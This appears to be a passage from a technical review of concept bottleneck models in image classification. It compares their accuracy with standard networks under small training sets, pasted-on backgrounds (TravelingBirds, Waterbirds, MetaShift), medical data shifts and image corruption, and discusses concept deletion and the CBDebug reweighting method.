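*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) introduced a bottleneck whose concepts are groups of similar image regions, such as beaks or patches of ice. The paper calls the method "data-efficient" because it needs only about 50 images per class to find these concepts. For ImageNet, a collection of everyday images in 1,000 classes, that is 96 percent fewer images than some other methods use. The term does not refer to needing few class labels, and the paper's main tests do not measure how accuracy changes as those labels become scarcer.

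Prasse and colleagues compare their bottleneck with a linear probe, which was more accurate on all five standard benchmarks. The gap was largest on ImageNet, where the probe reached 83.9 percent and the bottleneck at most 77.9. On MiT-States, which contains objects in different conditions, the best version of the bottleneck beat the probe by 43.3 percent to 37.3. But zero-shot CLIP, which uses the class names, reached 48.1 percent without any training images, so the bottleneck again beat only the black box that lacked those names.

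Prasse and colleagues left out CLIP with prompt tuning, a black-box method designed for small training sets, to focus on interpretable models. Prompt tuning typically keeps the class names and uses the labelled images to adjust the rest of the prompt. It is probably a much stronger baseline than a probe with random starting weights, because it starts with the same kind of knowledge as LaBo.

*Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) covers the same range of training sizes, testing its method on 11 datasets with 1 to 16 images per class. The method adds constraints to keep CLIP's features from drifting too far when there are few examples. The paper compares it with other ways of tuning CLIP, so the results don't show whether a bottleneck model would do better.

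### Conditions behind the wins and losses

Where bottlenecks most clearly outperformed competing models, they had useful information that those models lacked. On the knee x-rays this was the radiologists' scores, and in LaBo it was GPT-3's descriptions of the named classes. The advantage lasted only until the competing model had enough labelled images to make up for the missing information, which took about four images per class against LaBo and about ten against Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's bottleneck.

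A concept layer was not enough to make a model more accurate than a standard one, as V2C-CBM with random starting weights and CompDL both show. Human concept labels were not enough either, since the sequential bird model had them and was still less accurate than the standard model at every training size.

When training data are plentiful, the quality of the concepts largely determines how much accuracy a bottleneck loses. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), PS-CBM, a recent bottleneck, came within about four points of a linear probe on all eight datasets. It was more accurate than the probe on faces and on computer-generated birds, and about two points less accurate on CUB. LF-CBM, an older system, was less accurate than the probe by eight points on CUB and by 59 on the computer-generated birds.

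The knee x-rays are the main exception to the rule that more data remove the bottleneck model's advantage. The standard model was still less accurate even with all 21,340 training x-rays. The bottleneck model was trained with detailed scores for individual knees, which covered most of what determines the grade.

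## Birds pasted onto new backgrounds

In theory, a new background should affect a concept bottleneck model less than a standard network. Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test this. The bottleneck models were 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the standard network, their largest lead on any task without help from an expert.

### The dataset

CUB includes an outline of the bird in each photograph. Koh and colleagues used the outlines to cut out the birds and paste them onto scenes from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of location. They randomly assigned each of the 200 species its own category of scene. For example, every black-billed cuckoo in the training images appears on a forest path. For the test images, they shuffled these assignments, which moved the cuckoos to coffee shops. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show yellow-headed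 blackbirds that move from aircraft carriers to saunas.

A network that recognised only the backgrounds could get every training image right and almost every test image wrong. It would do worse than guessing, because the shuffled background usually matches a different species. Koh and colleagues modelled the dataset on Waterbirds, which has two classes and two kinds of background, and describe their version as more adversarial.

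The table compares the errors with those of the same four designs trained and tested on ordinary CUB photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Species wrong, CUB | Species wrong, TravelingBirds | Increase | Concepts wrong, CUB | Concepts wrong, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5 | 62.7 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 | 28.3 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
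| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 | 24.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

The standard model is the most accurate of the four on the original photos but the least accurate on TravelingBirds. There it misidentifies about 840 more of the 5,794 test birds than the joint or independent bottleneck does, a gap of about 14.5 percentage points. Differences between training runs are under two points, so they cannot explain the gap.

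The bottleneck models still get about half the birds wrong, at least twice their usual error rate. Under the invariance argument, the error rate should not rise if three assumptions hold. Two of them hold here by design. The majority-vote concepts identify the species completely, and the table that links species to concepts is the same in training and testing. The third assumption, that the concept predictor makes the same mistakes at the same rates on any background, must therefore be false.

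### Many species share each concept

Koh and colleagues attribute the bottleneck model's advantage to species sharing concepts. In training, cuckoos always appear on a forest path, but black wings appear against the backgrounds of every black-winged species, so the concept "black wing" is less closely tied to any one background.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose *m* of the 200 species have a certain concept and every species has equally many photographs. The correlation between the concept and the scene of one of those species is

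$$\phi=\sqrt{\frac{200-m}{199\,m}}$$

For the species label, *m* is 1 and the correlation is 1. Koh and colleagues kept only concepts that hold for at least ten species, so the correlation for a concept is at most 0.31. For a concept that 60 species share, it is 0.11. They meant the ten-species rule to remove rare concepts, but it also ensures that every concept appears on at least ten kinds of scene.

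However, the formula covers one scene at a time. All 200 scenes together still determine every concept exactly, so a network could predict the concepts from the scenes alone with no training errors. At most, concept labels make this shortcut harder to learn than the visible feature.

Concepts may be harder to predict from the background because each kind of scene appears in few training examples. The training data have about 30 photographs per species, and so about 30 of each kind of scene. If 60 species have black wings, learning to detect black wings helps on about 1,800 photographs, while learning that forest paths go with black wings helps on only about 30. For a standard network, learning to detect the bird has no such advantage, because the black-billed cuckoo and the forest path appear equally often. A forest path is also probably easier to tell from a coffee shop than one cuckoo is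 from another.

If this account is right, changing the background should reduce accuracy less for concepts shared by many species than for concepts shared by only ten or so. Koh and colleagues report only the average concept error, which cannot confirm or refute this.

### How much the background affects the concepts

When the birds are pasted onto new backgrounds, the average number of concept errors per photograph roughly doubles, from about four of the 112 concepts to about eight. A predictor that used only the bird's pixels would make the same mistakes on any background, so the concept predictions also depend on the background. Some of the increase may come from losing helpful clues, since ordinary CUB photographs show birds in their usual habitats, and some from misleading clues in the new scenes.

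A rough calculation suggests that the bottleneck models still predict concepts mostly from the bird. Koh and colleagues' accuracy figures for CUB imply that about a fifth of the concepts hold for a typical species, so two unrelated species would differ in up to about a third of the concepts, or 36 of 112. A predictor that took every concept from the shuffled background would make roughly that many mistakes, while the bottleneck models make only eight.

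Four extra concept errors per photograph could mean that the background completely overrides the bird in about one photograph in seven, or that it changes a few concepts in many photographs. The joint model misidentifies the species in an extra 28 percent of photographs, twice as many as the first possibility would explain. Most of the extra species errors therefore probably come from photographs with only a few wrong concepts. With 200 species, many of them similar, a few wrong concepts can be enough to change the answer.

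Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of the background more directly in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*. They compared a concept embedding model's concept vectors for original CUB photographs with those for the same birds on new backgrounds. The vectors often changed substantially. A plain bottleneck, with only one number per concept, may be less sensitive to the background.

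### Whether "wing" means the wing

The sharing explanation assumes that a network learns "black wing" from the wings in the images. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this on ordinary CUB photographs with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg color", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. Joint and independent bottleneck models gave similar results.

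These maps fit the view that the network recognises the species from the whole bird and then outputs that species' concepts, as Saralajew and colleagues also found when they restricted a network to small patches. Such a network could still cope with new backgrounds, because the whole bird is pasted onto them. But if the network recognises the species first, the background can affect the concepts, because in TravelingBirds the background also identifies the species. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models, so the maps are weak evidence about what the network uses.

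In their other experiment, which does not depend on saliency maps, they trained bottleneck models on the knee x-rays with one concept at a time. A predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 in the grade, depending on the concept. The joint model had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, although it had to estimate the concept from the x-ray, so its single concept unit must have carried other information about the grade. The sequential and independent models did about as well as the predictor with the true value, so they leaked far less.

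If joint training lets extra information through, some of it could be about the background. The results on TravelingBirds hint at this. The joint model's error rate was four percentage points lower than the independent model's on ordinary CUB, but the two tied on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds were changed.

A result from Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, suggests the opposite. Their bottleneck model was 79.8 percent accurate on CUB and 51.8 percent on TravelingBirds, nearly matching Koh and colleagues' joint model. They then rounded each concept prediction to yes or no and trained small decision trees to imitate the model's final step. If the unrounded numbers had carried misleading information about the scene, rounding should have reduced accuracy less on TravelingBirds than on CUB, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points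 on both. Part of that loss may come from the trees, which only approximate the final step, but the result suggests that the scene reduces accuracy mainly by flipping concept predictions between yes and no.

### The labels or the bottleneck

Koh and colleagues report no result on TravelingBirds for their multitask model, which is trained on the concept labels but has no bottleneck. The 14.5-point advantage could therefore come from the labels, the bottleneck or both.

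The bottleneck may well matter more here than it did on the knee x-rays. In a multitask network, the concept labels encourage the shared layers to represent wings and beaks, but the species output can still use any information about the scene in those layers. Since the scene is enough to identify the species in training, nothing pushes the output to rely on the wings instead. In a bottleneck model, information about the scene has to go through units that training ties to wings and beaks. A multitask error close to 48 percent would favour the labels as the explanation, and one close to 63 percent would favour the bottleneck.

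Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained several concept models on TravelingBirds, using a smaller image network than Koh and colleagues did. One was a hybrid model, whose unlabelled units let it use the background as freely as a multitask model can. Another was their own design, MixCEM, which represents each concept by a fixed vector plus an adjustment computed from the photograph. MixCEM shrinks the adjustment when its prediction of the concept is uncertain.

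On test images that kept the training scenes, the most accurate models were the concept embedding model, a variant of it called IntCEM, and MixCEM. All three compute part of their concept vectors from the photograph. They lost their lead after the shuffle, which turned the scene from a good clue into a bad one. The plain bottleneck, the hybrid and ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions, were then all more accurate than MixCEM, and MixCEM was more accurate than IntCEM.

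Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed concept representations explain this. A plain bottleneck passes on the same kind of signal for every black wing, whatever else is in the photograph, and ProbCBM also relies on fixed vectors. The final layer therefore has to use representations that hold for birds on any background. The hybrid model does not fit this explanation, because its unlabelled units can carry any information, including information about the background.

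The hybrid's good result is a sign that concept labels may protect a network even without a strict bottleneck. How much they protect it is unclear, because these rankings compare concept models only with one another. Adding Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' standard network, which has the hybrid's design but no concept labels, to the comparison would measure the labels' effect.

They also tested a version of TravelingBirds with 22 concepts instead of 112. MixCEM was then the most accurate model both before and after the backgrounds were shuffled. The plain bottleneck's advantage over MixCEM on new backgrounds therefore depends on a nearly complete list of concepts. With a short list, the bottleneck loses more accuracy by discarding useful features of the bird than it gains by excluding the background.

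### Newer networks without concepts

Koh and colleagues' standard model is an Inception-v3 network, a design from the mid-2010s. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) tested other networks, all trained only on species labels, on TravelingBirds. They also introduced a way to make a network ignore part of the image without giving it the bird's location.

Their method adds small subnetworks that divide the image into a grid at several stages of processing and select which cells to keep. The network sets the features in all other cells to zero before it predicts the species. Training starts with every cell active and gradually penalises the network until it keeps only about 25 or 35 percent of them. The only supervision is the species label. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the masked networks, it shows the version that did best on TravelingBirds.

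| Model | Concept labels? | CUB | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, standard (Koh and colleagues) | No | 82.5 | 37.3 |
| Inception-v3, joint bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | Yes | 80.1 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-101 (Alshami and colleagues) | No | 76.4 | 19.5 |
| ResNet-101 with masks | No | 82.6 | 45.1 |
| ResNet-50 (Alshami and colleagues) | No | 81.3 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 with masks | No | 83.9 | 65.2 |
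| ConvNeXt-tiny (Alshami and colleagues) | No | 87.9 | 59.5 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny with masks | No | 87.8 | 77.4 |

A better network is enough to beat the original bottleneck models. ConvNeXt-tiny, a design from 2022, beats the joint bottleneck by almost eight points without any concept labels, and masks increase the lead to 26 points. The masks add only about 7 percent to the network's size, so extra capacity probably doesn't explain the additional gain.

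The reason the masks end up on the bird is less clear. In training, a network that kept a quarter of the forest path would do as well as one that kept the cuckoo. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network that can keep only some features keeps those that generalise best. Their measurements agree with this. With masks, the share of ConvNeXt's saliency (a measure of which parts of the image influenced its answer) that fell on the bird rose from 74 to 85 percent. Tighter masks also gave higher accuracy, about 77 percent when the network kept a quarter of the cells and 71 percent when it kept 35 percent. This may be because a bird fits into a few neighbouring cells, while recognising a scene takes evidence from all over the image.

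ResNet-50 and Koh and colleagues' standard model are about equally accurate on CUB, but ResNet-50 is 13 points more accurate on TravelingBirds. That difference is nearly as large as the bottleneck's gain, so the choice of network and training settings can matter about as much as concepts do. The original comparison is still better evidence about concepts, because it used one network and changed only the training. But its standard model was unusually dependent on backgrounds, and concepts may help less in a network that relies on them less.

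To find out, someone would have to train ConvNeXt or ResNet-50 with a concept layer under the same settings. The closest comparison in Alshami and colleagues' results is with ECBM, a concept model built on ResNet-101. They quote a score of 58.4 percent for it, which is 39 points above the plain ResNet-101 and 13 above the masked one. But the plain ResNet-101 is a weak baseline, because it is less accurate on CUB than the smaller ResNet-50, which suggests that its training went poorly. The ECBM figure also comes from a different study with its own settings.

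Scores from some other studies are not comparable at all. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) crops every CUB and TravelingBirds image to a box around the bird before the network processes it, which removes much of the pasted scene and much of the difficulty. The model learns its features without human labels and describes each species by five features from a set of 50, so the average feature serves 20 species. Uncropped images would make it a good test of the sharing explanation, because if sharing protects a bottleneck, such a model should also cope well with full scenes.

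### Random scenes and real habitats

Koh and colleagues call TravelingBirds a "toy experiment". They say that whether a bottleneck helps depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing. They would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. For example, if each concept belonged to a single species, it would be tied to a single scene, and the argument that relies on species sharing concepts would fail.

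The random choice of scenes also favours the bottleneck. Ten species that share a concept get ten unrelated scenes, such as a sauna or a coffee shop. In nature, species that share a feature often share a habitat too, and then sharing a concept between species offers little protection against relying on the background. Many long-legged birds wade, for example, so "long legs" is associated with water however many species have them. Shen and colleagues show a bottleneck model wrongly reporting long legs, and suggest that the water in the picture may be the cause.

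Cai and colleagues' main experiment is closer to this situation. They trained six concept models on ordinary CUB photographs of birds in their natural surroundings, then tested them on birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Every model lost 15 to 20 points, even though no one had planted a false clue in the training data.

| Model | CUB accuracy | New scenes | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, rounded concepts | 72.5 | 56.2 | 56.1 |
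| Bottleneck, unrounded concepts | 74.2 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| ProbCBM | 76.3 | 60.2 | 61.1 |
| Coop-CBM | 79.1 | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 79.0 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| RECEM | 79.8 | 64.1 | 65.0 |

The last model, Cai and colleagues' own, extends the concept embedding model by training a separate part of the network to absorb information unrelated to the concepts, and by pulling each concept's vector towards its average over many birds. These changes added less than one point on ordinary photographs and four points on new scenes. The plain concept embedding model, by contrast, was another flexible model that lost most of its lead on new scenes. It beat the unrounded bottleneck by almost five points on CUB but by only about one on new scenes.

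Accuracy is barely higher on a black background than on new scenes. A black background contains no misleading clues, so most of the loss probably comes from missing habitat clues or from the unfamiliar look of a cut-out bird. The models in TravelingBirds have already seen cut-out birds in training. Cai and colleagues did not test a network without concepts, so their results cannot show whether a bottleneck makes a model depend less on natural habitats.

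## Other changes between training and test data

TravelingBirds suits concept bottleneck models unusually well, because all 112 of its concepts describe the bird and each species has its own unrelated scene in training. Most tests on other images take their concepts from a language model or a general word list and estimate them with CLIP or a similar network. They often have only two classes, each with a typical setting. Bottleneck models have beaten black boxes in some of these tests and lost badly in others.

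### Animals and vehicles in new settings

MetaShift groups everyday photographs by what appears alongside the main object, such as "cat with sink". Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar ran 12 tests on it, with four training sets for each of three pairs: cat and dog, bus and truck, elephant and horse. In the cat and dog tests, the cats in the training images are always on sofas or beds, while the dogs are with bags or boxes in one set and with boats or surfboards in another. The test images all show dogs with shelves.

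As in their tests with small training sets, the bottleneck is a linear regression on CLIP's scores for written phrases, and the black box is a linear probe. The bottleneck was more accurate in all 12 tests, usually by more than 10 percentage points and in the most extreme case by more than 50. GPT-4 wrote the phrases when asked for features that tell the classes apart. All 25 of its phrases for cats and dogs describe the animal's body or behaviour rather than a place.

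Each test uses images of only one of the two classes, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that answered "dog" every time would get 100 percent on the dogs with shelves. Part of the bottleneck's lead could therefore come from a general tendency to favour the tested class, which would lower its accuracy on cats.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. In the 1,700 training images, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors, while indoor dogs and outdoor cats made up between 0 and 13 percent. The test set contained both animals in a different mix of settings. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar checked by hand that no phrase described the environment. The bottleneck was again more accurate, and its lead grew as the unusual combinations became rarer. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees also benefited from using concept scores, so the advantage does not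 depend on linear regression.

They also trained on 750 images from CIFAR-10 and tested on ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The bottleneck scored 78.8 percent and the black box 70.4. Much of this lead may come from the small training set rather than the change of dataset. The black box fits 512 weights per class with no penalty on large weights. By the standard formula for linear regression, fitting that many weights to 750 images adds an error of about 2.2 times the noise variance, compared with 0.07 times for a bottleneck with 50 concepts. Testing the same two models on CIFAR-10 images would show how much of the lead exists without the change of dataset.

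### A bottleneck that made things worse

In *CONDA*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of bottleneck built on the same CLIP features. One used a general-purpose bank of concepts, such as textures, scenes and household objects. Another used concepts that GPT-3 wrote for the task. The third learned its own directions in CLIP's feature space to maximise accuracy, so its "concepts" had no human names. They compared these bottlenecks with a linear probe and zero-shot CLIP.

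Besides MetaShift, they used Waterbirds, which combines birds cut out of CUB photographs with land or water scenes. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two classes.

| Model | Waterbirds, usual settings | Waterbirds, changed settings | MetaShift, usual settings | MetaShift, changed settings |
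|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 82.6 | 61.1 | 95.7 | 94.7 |
| Linear probe | 97.4 | 54.1 | 97.3 | 80.4 |
| Bottleneck, general concept bank | 97.8 | 32.0 | 97.9 | 84.5 |
| Bottleneck, GPT-3 concepts | 98.8 | 46.2 | 98.0 | 83.7 |
| Bottleneck, unnamed learned concepts | 98.8 | 45.0 | 97.2 | 90.5 |

On MetaShift, all three bottlenecks beat the linear probe when the settings changed, which agrees with Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar. On the harder of the two classes, they led by 9 to 20 points. On Waterbirds, all three did worse than the probe, and the one with the general concept bank trailed it by 22 points. That bottleneck scored 32 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it must often have relied on the background. Choi and colleagues conclude that concept-based predictions are not inherently more robust than predictions from the underlying features.

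The concept bank explains the worst result. According to Choi and colleagues, it contained no bird concepts that would let the model predict the label without relying on the background. The model identified landbirds mainly from land-related concepts. The invariance argument requires the link between concepts and labels to stay the same, but this test changes the link between "water" and "waterbird". A bottleneck limited to these concepts has to use the background, whereas the linear probe can still use any information about the bird in CLIP's features.

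The concept bank may also have contributed to the MetaShift result. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, used the same source of general concepts, whose full list includes "cat" and "dog". They deleted both words before their own MetaShift test. If Choi and colleagues kept them, the bottleneck's concepts included the answer.

As Choi and colleagues define them, all of these bottlenecks are linear functions of CLIP's features, so the probe could in principle have matched any of them. The probe and the bottlenecks differ in which function training selects. They have nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images, so accuracy before the shift is almost no help in predicting how they will differ after it.

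### Bird concepts that respond to water

In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the concept list directly by dividing one list into bird concepts and background concepts. They used a version of Waterbirds whose training set contains no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. The full list had 533 concepts, including "beach", "forest" and the CUB attributes put into words. A penalty on the final layer limited the linear bottleneck to about ten concepts per class. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, for each group of test images.

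| Linear bottleneck | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selected concepts | 61.2 | 22.1 | 99.7 | 88.3 |
| Retrained on bird concepts only | 74.5 | 35.2 | 99.6 | 77.3 |
| Retrained on background concepts only | 50.1 | 14.6 | 99.6 | 86.9 |
| Background concepts deleted, no retraining | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Restricting the list to bird concepts raised accuracy by 13 points in both unfamiliar groups. The model trained on bird concepts beat the one trained on background concepts by more than 20 points in each group. But it lost 11 points on waterbirds on water, because it could no longer use the water to identify the bird.

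Even with only bird concepts, the bottleneck identified barely a third of the waterbirds on land. Scenery had been removed from its concept list, so the remaining dependence on the background probably comes from the concept scores. CLIP compares the whole picture with a phrase such as "gull-like body", so a picture of the sea may score higher than a picture of a forest, whichever bird is in it.

How a model detects concepts can matter as much as which concepts are on its list. Enouen and Galhotra tested two bottlenecks that need no concept labels. The post-hoc bottleneck uses CLIP's scores for written concepts. PIP-Net learns its concepts as recurring image patches and lets people inspect examples of each. Before any correction, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 25.8 percent for the post-hoc bottleneck and 71.9 percent for PIP-Net. On MetaShift, the post-hoc bottleneck did better, with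 84.5 percent against PIP-Net's 52.4 percent. Neither design is more robust in general, and the concepts alone may not explain these gaps because the two models also use different image networks.

The step from concepts to answer also affects accuracy. Bénard and colleagues replaced the linear final layer with an ensemble of decision trees, which they break down into one curve per concept. On Waterbirds with three concepts per class, this raised accuracy from 54.2 to 69.2 percent. Changing the detector from CLIP to SigLIP, a similar network, raised it further to 74.2 percent. With ten concepts per class and CLIP, the gain from the trees was smaller, at 70.4 percent against 67.8 for the linear layer.

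### Why deleting a concept is not enough

A readable concept list lets an expert see "beach" among the reasons for "waterbird" and delete it. But deleting the background concepts without retraining left accuracy at zero on both unfamiliar groups (bottom row of the table above).

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bottleneck gives each image the score

$$4\times\text{water}+1\times\text{seabird beak}-2.5$$

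and answers "waterbird" if the score is above zero. A waterbird on water scores 2.5, and a landbird on land scores −2.5. Deleting "water" leaves scores of −1.5 for every waterbird and −2.5 for every landbird, so the model now calls every bird a landbird. The beak still separates the two kinds perfectly, but the constant −2.5 was set for a model that also had the water. Changing it to −0.5 would repair the model. Retraining can make this adjustment and also give more weight to bird concepts that the original model neglected.

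Bénard and colleagues similarly describe their edited model as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left, but their printed scores do not fit this explanation. A model that always gave the same answer would be right about all landbirds or all waterbirds, whatever the background. The printed scores of 0, 0, 100 and 100 would instead mean that the model followed the background perfectly after losing its background concepts. An error in the table seems more likely. Either way, overall accuracy is 50 percent and worst-group accuracy is zero.

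They found the same weakness on MetaShift, using five classes of object. In one test, most training images of beds included cats, while the test images included dogs. Deleting the "cat" concept lowered the linear bottleneck's accuracy on beds from 78 percent to zero. Across six such changes, deletion never raised its accuracy and lowered the average from 85.0 to 78.1 percent. The average for the version with decision trees fell only from 84.8 to 83.1 percent.

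Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to mark the concepts they considered irrelevant to the task. Deleting these concepts lowered the post-hoc bottleneck's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8 to 13.9 percent but raised PIP-Net's slightly, from 71.9 to 74.4 percent. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the results differed because PIP-Net used 100 to 200 concepts and still had many useful ones after the deletion, while the post-hoc bottleneck used only 10 to 30.

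### Using deleted concepts to rebalance the data

Ordinary retraining after deletion can lead the model to use other background concepts, because the training images still pair each kind of bird with its usual background. In Enouen and Galhotra's experiment, the original model's main evidence for a landbird included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and retraining, "bamboo" replaced them.

Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to rebalance the training data. The bottleneck first scores every training image for each deleted concept, which gives a rough measure *v* of its background. CBDebug then makes a copy of the data in which the class labels *y* are shuffled at random, so that labels and backgrounds are unrelated. A classifier learns to estimate the probability η that a given pair of label and background comes from the shuffled copy. Each image receives the weight

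$$u=\frac{\eta(y,v)}{1-\eta(y,v)}$$

With a perfect classifier, this weight equals *P*(*y*)*P*(*v*)/*P*(*y*, *v*), which is the frequency the pair would have if label and background were independent, divided by its actual frequency. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95 percent of each appear on their usual background. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and a waterbird on land gets 0.25/0.025, or 10. After weighting, all four combinations count equally, so the background no longer helps predict the label.

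If a combination is very rare, a few images receive enormous weights and training becomes unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters images with low weights. For example, it might blend 75 percent of an image of a waterbird on water with 25 percent of a picture of bamboo and keep the label "waterbird".

The table gives worst-group accuracy for the post-hoc bottleneck. In two columns, GPT-3.5 replaced the students and judged each concept from its name. The CelebA task is to distinguish blonde from dark hair, and the misleading clue is the person's gender.

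| Treatment | Waterbirds, students | Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | MetaShift, students | CelebA, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 |
| Deletion only | 13.9 | 2.5 | 73.9 | 6.5 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 38.0 | 84.4 | 22.2 |
| Deletion and weighted retraining | 55.6 | 61.9 | 87.3 | 53.3 |
| Full CBDebug | 51.9 | 58.3 | 89.3 | 51.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the weights. Blending in other pictures adds two points on MetaShift but lowers scores by two to four points on the other datasets. The results are also unstable. With student feedback on Waterbirds, CBDebug's score has a standard deviation of 16 points, so the differences between the last two rows are unreliable, though the improvement over deletion alone is still reliable. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy rose, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 percent.

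The feedback did not have to be precise. On Waterbirds, pairs of students who examined the same written concepts agreed on only about half of their choices. GPT-3.5 deleted more concepts than the students did, and retraining after its deletions worked somewhat better. Its instructions defined a misleading concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object, so it mainly had to separate names of body parts from names of places. The task would be harder if the misleading clue were itself a body part. It would also be harder if a clue misled for only one class, because CBDebug cannot delete a concept for one class and keep it for another.

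### Medical images

In medicine, the incidental feature is often something nobody has thought to list, such as traces of a particular scanner. Wang and colleagues define two conditions that known concepts must satisfy to protect a model from such a shortcut. First, changing the shortcut must not change the concepts, just as a patient's bone spur stays the same when a different scanner is used. Second, once the concepts are known, the shortcut must add nothing to the prediction. Neither condition can be tested without knowing what the shortcut is, so a hospital has to use medical knowledge to judge whether they are plausible.

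Their simplest example shows both the benefit and the cost of a bottleneck. It adds a shortcut *S*, which always equals *C* in training, to their model *Y* = *C* + *U* of known and unknown concepts. Every prediction of the form

$$\hat Y=(1-t)\,C+U+t\,S$$

then fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of *t*. Linear regression with the smallest possible weights chooses *t* = 0.5, so half of the weight that belongs to the concept goes to the shortcut.

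If *S* is unrelated to *C* at a new hospital, and both have a variance of 1, the standard model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. If *U* is also unrelated to *C*, a bottleneck that uses only *C* has an error equal to the variance of *U* at both hospitals, so it is better at the new hospital only if that variance is below 0.5. If the unknown findings matter as much as the known ones, the standard model still has half the bottleneck's error after its shortcut has failed.

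Wang and colleagues' alternative is to keep a side channel and make it expensive. Let θ_c be the weights on the concepts and θ_x the weights on everything else. Training adds the penalty

$$\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1+\sqrt{\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1^2+\lVert\theta_c\rVert_2^2}$$

A weight of 1 has a penalty of 1 if it is on a concept and 2 if it is on anything else. In the example, the total penalty is 3.08 at *t* = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 2.41 at *t* = 0. The model therefore replaces the shortcut with the concept but keeps *U*, which has no substitute. They strengthen the penalty as far as possible without making the model significantly less accurate on validation data. When their two conditions hold, concepts can protect a linear model in this way without a strict bottleneck.

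Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Jabbour and colleagues in which a model that used only such a protected representation beat a standard model when shortcuts were present. The representation can come from a network trained on a related task, as long as the shortcut in the new task is unlikely to be a shortcut in the old one. It need not consist of named concepts.

Tests with real medical images are less encouraging. Choi and colleagues used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The linear probe's accuracy was 92.1 percent in the original setting and 93.7 percent at new hospitals. The bottleneck with GPT-3's concepts was more accurate than the probe in the original setting, at 94.2 percent, but less accurate at the new hospitals, at 91.8 percent. The bottleneck with the general concept bank was less accurate than the probe in both settings. Only the bottleneck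 with unnamed learned concepts stayed ahead of the probe at the new hospitals, at 95.0 percent, but its concepts have no medical names for a doctor to check.

Enouen and Galhotra tested models on skin-lesion images, where incidental features such as rulers, ink marks and hair were linked to the diagnosis in training. The post-hoc bottleneck scored 39.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, so it tended to rank harmless lesions as more dangerous than malignant ones. The model relied on other concepts even though its concept bank included eight suitable ones from dermatology. CBDebug raised the score to 58.0, which is still too low to be useful.

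### Noise, blur and tiny changes

Noise or blur, which Choi and colleagues call a low-level shift, does not change whether a bird has black wings or what black wings imply about its species. An ideal concept detector would be unaffected, so if a bottleneck fails, its concept scores must have changed. The advice for misleading backgrounds, to choose concepts unrelated to the background, does not help here because "beak" can be as hard to detect in a blurred photograph as "beach".

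They tested this on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. The linear probe lost 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. The bottleneck with the general concept bank lost 10 and 14, and the one with GPT-3's concepts lost 14 and 16. The bottleneck with unnamed concepts lost 6.5 and 11.5, and was the most accurate model on both corrupted sets. Human-worded concepts gave no protection against corruption in this test, even though the researchers used a version of CLIP trained to withstand small pixel changes.

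The bottleneck with unnamed concepts may lead partly because the probe was a weak baseline. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the bottleneck scored 83.9 percent and the probe 66.7 percent. If the bottleneck is a linear function of the same features, as described, a well-trained probe should have scored close to it.

Zero-shot CLIP shows that robustness to one kind of change implies little about robustness to the other. It was the most accurate model in the table above when the backgrounds changed, but it lost 24 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, far more than any of the trained models.

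Image corruption and changed backgrounds also call for different repairs. Choi and colleagues adjusted a deployed bottleneck model using unlabeled test images. When the images were corrupted, the most effective step was adjusting the concept directions until each class's concept scores again resembled those from training. When the backgrounds changed, that step had almost no effect, and refitting the final layer brought most of the gain. This fits the idea that corruption disturbs the concept scores, while a new background breaks the link between concepts and classes.

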